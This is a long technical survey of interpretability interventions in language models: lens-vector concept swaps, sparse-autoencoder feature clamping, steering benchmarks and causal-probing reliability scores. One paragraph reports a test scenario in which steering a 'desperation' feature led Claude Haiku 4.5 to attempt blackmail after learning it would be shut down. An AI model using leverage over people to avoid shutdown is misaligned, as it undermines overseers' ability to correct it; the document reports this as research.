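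A lens vector promotes its own token by construction, so it proves little when a swap from "soccer" to "rugby" changes the sport the model names when asked what it was thinking of. A swap is more informative when the model has to derive its answer from the swapped concept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but answers "6" after a swap from "spider" to "ant". A test on 50 prompts, each with an unstated intermediate concept, swapped that concept for a random one from the same category. The answer predicted for the new concept became the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another prompt asked in Chinese for the antonym of "small". Exchanging the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", so the swap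 is unlikely to have worked by copying a word form.

The vector for "ant" could still contain a trace of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the two answers directly, at different depths. If the concept swap worked only through a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. The concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

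Gurnee and colleagues also applied the same swap to several questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, main language and continent when asked for each. They tested four questions in each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words). The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the unedited activation contained little of the original concept, as expected from the formula for the change. Country swaps were the most reliable, and number words did poorly. Either the model processes small numbers differently, or the lens vectors for number words do not match its representation of them.

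One concept may also have several representations with different uses. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a Spanish passage followed by a question, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations over the question's tokens. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern held across eight passages. A researcher who tested only the continuation might have concluded that the swap had failed.

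A similar test used the number of characters in a line of text. Changing every count in the forties to the corresponding count in the sixties changed the count the model reported from 46 to 65 and the first letter of that count from "F" to "S", but it did not change where the model broke the line. The lens swap therefore replaces the version of a concept that the model can report and reason with, but the model may use another version for routine tasks.

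### Concepts that no single token names

A lens vector belongs to one token, but "black hole" takes two. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" ignores word order, so "hole black" would get the same direction. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, introduce Concept Lens, which derives a direction from the way the model processes the whole phrase. They put the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states an unrelated fact about Paris. They average the activations over the words of that fact and subtract the part that does not depend on the phrase. Those words are the same for every concept, so the direction cannot reflect differences in the tokens at those positions. But attention can carry the wording of the phrase forward, so the activations there may still contain it.

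To check the directions, they split each of 500 single-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". In each of five models, the word's own lens vector was the closest of the 500 to the derived direction for at least 98% of words. Using the first piece or the average of the pieces instead found the right word in at most 66.8% of cases.

The swap experiment used 1,200 pairs of prompts that ask the same kind of question about different concepts. For example, one prompt describes a black hole and asks what its boundary is called, and the answer is "event horizon". While the model read one prompt, the edit removed that prompt's concept from the last 12 positions and added the partner prompt's concept at the last few. The strength of the addition was taken from an unedited run on the partner prompt, so it was not tuned to the result of the swap. A swap counted as clean if the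 partner's answer was among the ten most likely continuations and the original answer was not. The figures are percentages of 2,400 trials per model.

| Model | Remove the old concept, add the new | Add only | Remove only | Add a random direction at the same strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
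| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Addition accounts for the gain of function. In Llama-3.1-8B, removal alone brought the partner's answer into the top ten in only 4.0% of trials, about as often as a random addition did (3.6%). Removal still helps by suppressing the old answer, which addition alone often left in place.

The random directions show that the size of the addition does not explain its effect, but a direction for "black hole" could still merely raise the scores of related phrases such as "event horizon". The experiment uses only one question per pair, so it cannot test this possibility as the France and China swaps do. Reaching the top ten is also a more lenient criterion than becoming the most likely answer.

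Other concepts correspond to several tokens. A picture of the Canadian flag evokes "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple", and no word in the input ties the concept to any one of them. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Jiahao Huang and Jun Wang (2026) studied such cases in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They represented each country by a set of lens vectors. Some sets contained the vectors for different forms of the country's name. For others, a greedy procedure picked the vectors that best reconstructed the difference between an activation and the average activation for other countries. Huang and Wang compared four ways of using these vectors.

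| Edit | Edited activation | Source of the new content |
|---|---|---|
| Pair swap | The recipient with the coordinates of two name tokens exchanged | The recipient's own coordinates |
| Subspace replacement | (I − P)h_recipient + P h_donor | The donor's part along both countries' directions |
| Ablation and injection | The recipient without the old country's directions, plus a scaled average for the new country | A class average |
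| Full replacement | h_donor | The donor's whole activation |

Subspace replacement applies the general component swap to several directions at once. Lens vectors are not orthogonal to one another, so P must project onto the span of the chosen vectors, not onto each one separately. If B is the matrix whose columns are these vectors, then P = BB⁺, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, subspace replacement changed nearly every answer when the question asked for the country, whichever set of directions it used. Answers were harder to change when the question asked for the capital. With the Canadian flag and Australia as the new country, a pair swap left the answer at "Ottawa", while subspace replacement with 25 greedy directions per country produced "Canberra". Five greedy directions per country were enough to redirect nearly all the capital answers, but the broadest set of word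 forms, with about eight directions per country, redirected fewer than half. Ablation and injection became less reliable as the greedy sets grew. This method suppressed the old capital more strongly than subspace replacement did, but the new capital also fell in the ranking.

A high success rate alone is not a reason to prefer the broader set. As P includes more directions, subspace replacement approaches full replacement, which copies everything the donor contains and reached every target in the experiments where Huang and Wang used it as a reference. They kept the names of capitals out of the greedy sets for this question. However, the donor run used the same question about the new flag, so its later activations probably already contained the new capital. The remaining directions could carry part of it, since Huang and Wang edited all the decoder's layers, including the late ones.

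They also varied the question. When Tunisia replaced Ireland, four of six related answers changed as intended, including the capital and the currency code. This is weaker evidence than Gurnee and colleagues got from varying the question, because they made an identical swap every time. Here the donor run answered each new question, so each patch could have copied the answer. A donor run that always asked for the name of the country would avoid this problem.

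Huang and Wang also tested whether the country's component was necessary. They first restored it in a run with a plain grey image, which recovered about 85% of the capitals when they used 35 directions per country. Then, in the run with the flag, they replaced the same component with its values from the grey-image run. Only 15% of cases showed both effects, with the first edit recovering the answer and the second destroying it. The component can deliver the concept, but the model usually has other ways to reach the capital.

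### Exchanging everything else

The opposite edit tests whether the chosen directions hold all of the concept. It keeps the recipient's part along those directions and takes everything else from the donor:

ĥ = h_recipient + (I − P)(h_donor − h_recipient)

If P isolates the concept, the ordinary swap should have the full effect and this residual swap should have none. The toy example shows how much the result depends on the donor. The recipient is again "key", and the direction is the faulty (0.8, 0.6, 0). The figures are logit differences in the network that uses number, where the unedited value is −2.

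| Donor | Swap along the direction | Swap of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs", another sentence | +2.48 | −2.48 |
| "keys", same sentence | +0.56 | −0.56 |

The faulty direction passes the test when the donor is "dogs". Only the swap along the direction changes the verb, because this donor changes number and animacy together and the direction captures most of both. When the donor is "keys", each swap produces part of the effect, so some information about number lies outside the direction. The residual swap can therefore expose a direction that misses part of the concept, if the donor differs in little else, but it cannot show whether the direction also carries information about other concepts.

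*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses both swaps to study why a language model notices some injected concepts and not others. The experimenters added vectors for 500 concepts to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the two groups' mean vectors gives a direction that might simply make the model answer "yes". If it did, swapping the vectors' components along this direction between the groups should reverse the detection rates, and swapping the rest should have no effect.

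| Concepts | Unedited | Direction from the other group | Everything else from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap moved the detection rate roughly halfway towards the other group's. That is a notable effect for a single direction, but it did not isolate the signal. Some of the change may come from combining parts of two different concepts, which one could measure by swapping parts within the same group. A separate experiment in the same paper is also evidence against detection depending on a single direction. If it did, adding the difference between two concept vectors and adding its opposite could not both trigger a report, but for pairs of usually detected concepts, both did in 23.3% of cases.

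Even a successful residual swap does not prove that later layers read the concept directly from the residual. They might recover the concept from it and write it back along the directions that the researcher left alone. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 90 prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. They first estimated a direction for each concept without using the lens, by taking a mean difference over prompts that hint at the concept in different ways and ask different questions about it. They then split this direction into a residual and a combination of up to 25 lens vectors, which typically explained only 10–15% of the direction's variance.

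Swapping the lens part redirected 61% of the answers, about the same as swapping the plain lens vectors (60%), while swapping the remainder redirected 28%. When the remainder was swapped but the concept's lens coordinates were held at their unedited values throughout the later computation, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the lens directions. Variance explained was a poor guide to influence, since the lens part explained less variance than the remainder but redirected more answers.

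This division does not hold for every kind of information. Huang and Wang describe a 2026 experiment in which Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis split activations in a similar way, then swapped each part between runs where a model accepted an answer supplied in the prompt and runs where it did not. In Llama and Qwen models, swapping the part that the lens reconstructs did not change how often the models accepted the answer, but swapping the remainder made them accept it less often.

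## Setting a sparse-autoencoder feature to a new value

For a component swap, the researcher has to find directions for a concept chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead learns many directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher then searches them for one that matches the concept.

### Changing one coefficient

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients, one for each feature in its dictionary:

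a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and σ sets small values to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The decoder has a direction d_i for each feature and adds these directions up in proportion to the coefficients:

h_rec = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_m d_m + b

Here b is a constant vector, and the number of features m is much larger than the number of entries in h. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately from few active features. The reconstruction error, h − h_rec, is the part of h that the dictionary doesn't capture.

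To write in feature i, the researcher replaces its coefficient a_i with a chosen value v and runs the decoder. This is called clamping. If the researcher then adds the original error back, as Jørgensen and Hansen do in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), all the other terms cancel:

ĥ = h + (v − a_i) d_i

Clamping therefore steers along the feature's decoder direction, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. If the coefficient already equals the target value v, clamping changes nothing, so it avoids the overshoot that comes from adding a fixed vector.

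*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) leave out the reconstruction error, so their edits also delete whatever the dictionary failed to capture, even when v equals the original coefficient. In the toy example, suppose the dictionary has clean features for "plural" and "living being" but none for context. Writing in "plural" turns "key" into (1, −1, 0.5) with the error and (1, −1, 0) without it. A run that decodes the unchanged coefficients shows how much of an effect comes from the missing error.

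### Choosing the value

The formula leaves v open, and each common choice tests a different claim.

| Value written in | What a success supports | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The coefficient in a chosen donor | The amount in that input is enough | The donor may be unusual, or the feature may be inactive there |
| The average over inputs where the feature is active | A typical amount is enough | Weak activations may have little to do with the concept |
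| The highest coefficient on natural text | The strongest natural amount is enough | The maximum depends on how much text the researcher searched |
| A multiple of that maximum | The direction can change the output | The network does not produce this amount on that text |

The first choice resembles a component swap but copies only this feature's value from the donor, so none of the donor's other features come along. Any leakage of other concepts must come from the feature's own direction. A feature that has no effect when set to its average may still work when strongly active, so failure at its natural maximum is better evidence that the feature does not produce the behaviour by itself in that context.

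Larger values magnify small errors in the direction. Suppose the decoder direction for "plural" is (0.99, 0.14, 0), which includes a small animacy component. The feature is inactive on "key", and its highest natural coefficient is 2. The last two columns give the logit difference in the two imaginary networks.

| Value | Edited "key" | Network using number | Network using animacy |
|---|---|---|---|
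| 0 (unedited) | (−1, −1, 0.5) | −2 | −2 |
| 2 (natural maximum) | (0.98, −0.72, 0.5) | +1.96 | −1.44 |
| 10 (five times the maximum) | (8.9, 0.4, 0.5) | +17.8 | +0.8 |

Setting the feature to its natural maximum changes the output to "are" only in the network that uses grammatical number. Setting it to five times that maximum changes the output in both networks, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

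*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a well-known 2024 demonstration in which Adly Templeton and colleagues clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. When asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, the model originally answered "Walk", but with the feature clamped it suggested walking across a bridge. The bridge fits the feature's label, but the experiment does not show that the feature has this effect at natural strength.

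Other researchers set the value relative to the recipient. Bhalla and colleagues use a multiple of the largest coefficient that any feature has in the recipient's activation, while Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the largest coefficient in the prompt. This makes the chosen feature dominant, but it may push a normally weak feature far above its usual range. Jørgensen and Hansen try values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and select the best for each feature. They evaluate it on separate prompts, which gives a fair estimate of how well the feature can steer, but choosing the best value still selects for success, as tuning the strength of a mean difference does. Ronge and colleagues repeated feature steering on Llama 3.1 and found it sensitive to the size of the edit, the layer and the context, so a result at one value may not hold at another.

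### Why a feature's inputs can mislabel its effect

Training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually label each one by collecting text that activates it and asking a language model to describe what the examples share. They then use another prompt to test whether the description predicts the feature's activation on new text. Ronge and colleagues point out that neither step measures how the feature affects the behaviour of the model it came from.

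A feature's label can be wrong about which inputs activate the feature, about what strengthening it does, or about both. Bhalla and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that sometimes represented "beans" or "coffee beans", and strengthening it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. Labels based on the most strongly activating examples may also miss meanings that appear at lower activations. Even a label that describes the inputs accurately may not predict the effect, because the encoder determines when the feature is active, while the effect depends on how later layers use the decoder direction.

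In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) show that two similar features can affect a model's answer differently. The note was published in May on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, and they ask readers to treat it as preliminary. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the network's MLPs. Two features were active at the same token in a question about the colour of grass. Both activated most strongly on text about green, and both directly promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left it unchanged.

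The features' connections to later features explain the difference. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green". Feature A connects to features for the six-character hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours. When the question was the hex value of green, suppressing A did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and varied the information they gave it about them. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

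| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the activating text alone was barely better than guessing, but Goel and colleagues had chosen the groups because their features looked alike. Using downstream connections helped, though the size of the improvement is uncertain with only ten groups. All ten tests used loss-of-function edits.

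The paper's one gain-of-function example involves features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Adding one desperation feature made it attempt blackmail, while adding the other candidates had no effect. That feature was the only candidate whose downstream connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a single case.

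### Features that detect and features that write

Arad and colleagues measure a feature's relation to its inputs and its outputs separately. For both scores, they first apply the network's output weights to the decoder direction and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that then ranks highest. The score is the change in

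(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

when they amplify the feature. They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both.

Two features illustrate the difference between a high output score and a high input score. A layer-22 feature with an output score of 0.81 promotes the word "hair". At moderate strength, it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A layer-8 feature with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero responds to the word "primary". At moderate strength, it had no noticeable effect on the text, and at high strength, it made the model repeat "school".

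Arad and colleagues count the second feature as a failure for steering, which is reasonable if the goal is fluent text about a chosen topic. But for a gain-of-function test, its result is at least as informative as the first feature's. The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", so later layers must have used what the edit inserted. The "hair" feature may only have raised the score of "hair" through the direct route to the output. The output score cannot distinguish a direct effect from one that depends on later layers, because it is higher for features that promote the tokens the output weights predict.

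Some features with high scores on both measures behave like "primary". One that responds to "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "mission" produced "statement". Arad and colleagues suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering because they produce words that often accompany the label rather than the label itself. These words are derived answers, but they are stronger evidence that the edit inserted a word than that it inserted a concept, since "lenses" follows from the English phrase "contact lenses" and not from the general idea of contact.

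### Features for a single token

An autoencoder feature can also encode token identity. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants. These were rare, making up 1.48% of a layer's dictionary size in GPT-2 small and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. In GPT-2 small, 91% of them were in the first layer. Activating one in an early layer would probably be much like typing the word into the prompt, so it is a poor way to test a concept.

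For the causal tests, published in July, Cho and colleagues selected features by their decoder directions. A feature qualified if its direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. They then deleted it wherever it was active:

ĥ = h − a_i d_i

The experiment measured how deleting a feature that belonged to a single token changed that token's logit. The controls were random features from the same autoencoder that did not belong to a single token and whose average activation was within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and autoencoder, deleting single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did.

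Some of this follows almost directly from the output weights. In a separate check, these weights also matched 89% of single-token features to the token that activated them most, so removing such a feature's direction directly lowers that token's logit. The activation-matched controls don't account for this, because their directions need not point towards any token. Cho and colleagues therefore added a second comparison with features whose directions were equally close to a token's embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine settings. The direct effect was largest in late layers, while deletions in early layers disturbed the following layers more.

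The result also depended on the autoencoder. With the LlamaScope autoencoders, deleting a feature left the token within twice its original rank at the edited layer in 96–98% of cases, which suggests other features carried the same word. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the figure was 62–71%. But Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the difference may come partly from the models. A token-matched comparison of two autoencoder families on the same Gemma models also found a difference.

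All of these causal tests are ablations, so they do not show that activating a feature makes the network behave as if the word were present.

### Injecting features into neutral inputs

Diera and Scherp did insert features in the semantic-relations experiment described earlier. They placed the unrelated word pairs in sentences like "A and B are connected", so the edit did not have to overcome an existing relation.

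They ranked features by their weight in a linear classifier of the relations, then chose the smallest set with at least 90% of the effect of the top 327 features (1% of the dictionary). Injecting this set into Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of inputs classified as the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. The increase was at most 9 points in GPT-2 and 25 in Pythia-70M. Random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect of the chosen features.

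The random control is weaker than it looks because the same kind of classifier both selects the features and measures the result. A linear classifier's score changes by each feature's weight times the change in that feature's coefficient, so the features with the largest weights will usually beat a random set, whether or not the language model uses them. Diera and Scherp also do not specify the values they injected, so it is unclear whether naturally occurring values would be enough.

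When the wording was changed to "A occurs with B", the increase in Llama, averaged over the relations, fell from 72 to 48 points. It was 70 points when the input contained only the two words. The signal therefore persists to some extent when the wording changes. A stronger test would inject the features at their natural values and prompt the model itself to say how the words are related.

### Comparisons with lenses, probes and mean differences

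Whether autoencoder features make good edits also depends on how well the alternatives work. Bhalla and colleagues made an early comparison on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to make the models mention ten topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. Besides autoencoders, they tested linear probes, steering vectors from mean differences, and two lenses. The logit lens applies the network's output weights to an activation in an earlier layer, and the tuned lens first applies a learned linear transformation. To edit with a lens, they raised one token's score and converted the scores back into an activation.

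An intervention counted as successful if the topic word appeared in the output, and another model rated the output's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. While coherence stayed within a point of its normal level, the lenses succeeded in about 50–60% of cases. The other internal edits had a worse trade-off between success and coherence, and autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activation to succeed. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of the internal edits.

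The success measure favours the lenses because a lens edit is designed to raise a particular word's score. The probes classified every training and test example correctly but often steered poorly, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations in the training data.

More recent preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B compared mean differences with autoencoder features. They rotated an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Mean differences for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female had a large effect at much smaller angles than autoencoder directions did, and most autoencoder directions behaved like random ones.

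This may explain why researchers often need such large clamp values, and it is evidence against the idea that each dictionary direction is a unit of the network's computation. But the two directions being compared don't represent the same concept. Switching from English to Mandarin affects nearly everything the model writes, and a mean difference can combine many features involved in the switch, while a single autoencoder feature may cover only a small part of it.

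In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compare methods on the same concepts. They took 500 concept labels at a time from autoencoders for Gemma-2 models and had a language model write examples of each concept. They computed the mean differences from these examples. A judge rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B, including a later attempt by Arad and colleagues. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

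| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the original autoencoder results. Part of that improvement appeared before they selected any features, probably because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Selection raised the score to 1.9 times their own unfiltered result at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The filter also discards concepts whose features score low, while the mean-difference results cover all concepts.

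The benchmark's design puts autoencoders at a further disadvantage. If a feature's label is wrong, the autoencoder steers towards the wrong concept, while the mean difference is still computed from examples of the right one. An autoencoder's score therefore depends on the quality of its labels as well as its directions. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling features with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gave their posts. They looked for features that were active on most posts with a given tag and few without it, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. With these labels, autoencoders scored close to LoRA on several sites, though they remained below prompting.

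Removing the output score from their selection made little difference. Text that activates a feature can therefore predict the feature's effect fairly well when the match is very good. This qualifies the pessimistic result that Goel and colleagues found with look-alike features. But the 50 best matches are weak evidence about a typical feature. The tags may also be easier to steer towards than the original labels, since prompting improved too.

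Later work has not settled how to select features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. *From Input to Output* (2026) selects features using descriptions of both what activates them and how they affect the output. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, this method scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter, averaged over different shares of features kept, and 23.2% higher than no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter here, unlike in Arad and colleagues' larger model.

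Directions trained for steering do much better than autoencoder features. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a learned shift of the activations scored 0.867 on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-2B, against 0.914 for LoRA. Since shifting activations can steer almost as well as fine-tuning, autoencoder features probably score low more because of their directions and labels than because of the type of edit. But the learned shift was trained to produce the desired text, which selects for success even more directly than tuning a clamp value does. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the concept along that direction.

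## Measuring whether only one concept changed

A steering benchmark such as AxBench scores whether the desired concept appears in the text and whether the text stays relevant and fluent. An edit could get the top score while changing several other concepts, because the benchmark doesn't score those changes. To show that an edit changed only one concept, a researcher has to measure its effect on that concept and on everything else.

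### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn both quantities into scores. They train a classifier for each property, such as the subject's grammatical number, and apply it to the activation before and after the edit. Each time, the classifier gives a probability for every value of the property. The total variation distance measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are:

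δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

Completeness is how fully the edit changed the tested concept. If the edit writes in "plural", the goal p_goal gives "plural" a probability of 1, and

completeness = 1 − δ(p_after, p_goal)

Selectivity is how little the edit changed a bystander, a property it should have left alone:

selectivity = 1 − δ(q_after, q_before) / m

Here m is the largest distance possible from q_before, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With several bystanders, the researcher averages their scores. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

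reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Take the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", and suppose an edit writes "plural" into the representation of the subject's number. If the classifier then gives a plural subject a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. The bystander is the number of "keys", and the probability that it is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The largest possible distance is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.64. Their ordinary average would be 0.7. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so its ordinary average is about 0.5, but its harmonic mean is close to 0.

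An edit with the two scores swapped, 0.5 for completeness and 0.9 for selectivity, also has a reliability of 0.64, but it fails in a different way. Low completeness can make a researcher miss a concept that the network uses. The more serious error in a gain-of-function test is crediting the concept with an effect that came from something else, which can happen when selectivity is low. Reporting both scores is therefore better than reporting reliability alone.

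### Classifiers that take no part in the edit

Canby and colleagues call these classifiers validation probes. Some edits use a probe to find a direction, and if the same probe were also used to evaluate the result, an edit could score well because of the probe's errors. To avoid this, they trained the validation probes on 40% of their sentences and the editing probes on another 40%, then tested on the remaining 20%.

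Canby and colleagues also discarded sentences from the validation probes' training data until the subject's number and the nearby noun's number no longer predicted each other. If plural subjects tend to occur near plural nouns, a probe for the noun's number may partly rely on the subject's number. Its output would then change whenever an edit changed the subject's number, even if the edit left the noun's number intact. They kept the correlation in the data for the editing probes because researchers often cannot remove it in practice.

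Neither precaution ensures that the network uses what the probe reads. A network might store grammatical number in two coordinates but use only the second to determine the verb, while the validation probe reads only the first. Editing the first coordinate would then give a high completeness score without changing the verb, and editing the second would change the verb but give a score near 0. Selectivity has the same weakness, because a bystander probe can lower the score for harmless changes and miss harmful ones.

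The accuracy of a more flexible probe is harder to interpret because the probe can learn more of the task itself. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the extreme example of some image-captioning systems, which train a language model on the output of a fixed image encoder. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but it clearly learns much of the captioning task. A linear probe is less likely to do this, but it misses anything the network represents non-linearly. Canby and colleagues found the same main trends with linear and non-linear probes, so their ranking of edits does not depend on which kind they used.

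### Six edits to the subject's number

The experiment used BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in a masked word from the words on both sides. The sentences came from Wikipedia, with the verb masked. The bystander was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb when that noun was not the subject. Canby and colleagues edited the activation at the masked position with six methods. AlterRep moves an activation across the boundaries of linear probes. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a non-linear probe within a fixed distance of the original activation. INLP and RLACE remove directions that carry the property. The table gives each method's scores in the final layer, at the edit strength that made it most reliable.

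| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Opposite value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Opposite value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Opposite value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Opposite value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

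No method scored high on both measures, and making an edit stronger eventually reduced its selectivity. The three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. The highest scores came from PGD and FGSM in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers.

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear classifiers, so the quality of the directions cannot explain the large difference in completeness. The scoring may explain part of it. Every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation like the one a removal aims for, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge. The score for removals also requires the probe to give every value the same probability, but a classifier with no evidence tends to output the proportions in its training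 data. If 70% of the subjects were singular, a perfect removal could leave the probe at 0.7 and 0.3, and its completeness would be only 0.6. The experiment therefore shows that changing a value is easier to verify than removing it, but gives weaker evidence that changing it works better.

Unedited BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time. More reliable edits generally lowered this accuracy more, and AlterRep brought it close to zero at most strengths. But the gradient methods affected the verb most at strengths above their most reliable one, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. Choosing the strength of a gradient edit by its effect on the verb would therefore have produced a less selective edit than choosing it by reliability.

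### The same scores in a larger model

Later work has applied the same scores to a larger, newer model than BERT. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and of the much smaller Pythia-70M. They used sentences from the same Wikipedia dataset and compared three of the earlier methods with their own, HDMI.

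| Method | Completeness, Llama | Selectivity, Llama | Reliability, Llama | Reliability, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

AlterRep again beat the gradient methods in Llama, but not in Pythia. These experiments cover only the final layer, so they do not test whether the best method still changes with depth.

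HDMI shows why a high reliability score is not enough. It edits the activation without a probe, moving it in the direction that most increases logit("are") − logit("is"). In the final layer, ignoring normalisation, that direction is u_are − u_is, the difference between the two words' output weights, so the edit changes the verb by construction. It scores well on completeness because, just before the output, the subject's number and the form of the coming verb are nearly the same information. The edit is useful for controlling the model, but its success is not evidence that the model uses number to choose the verb.

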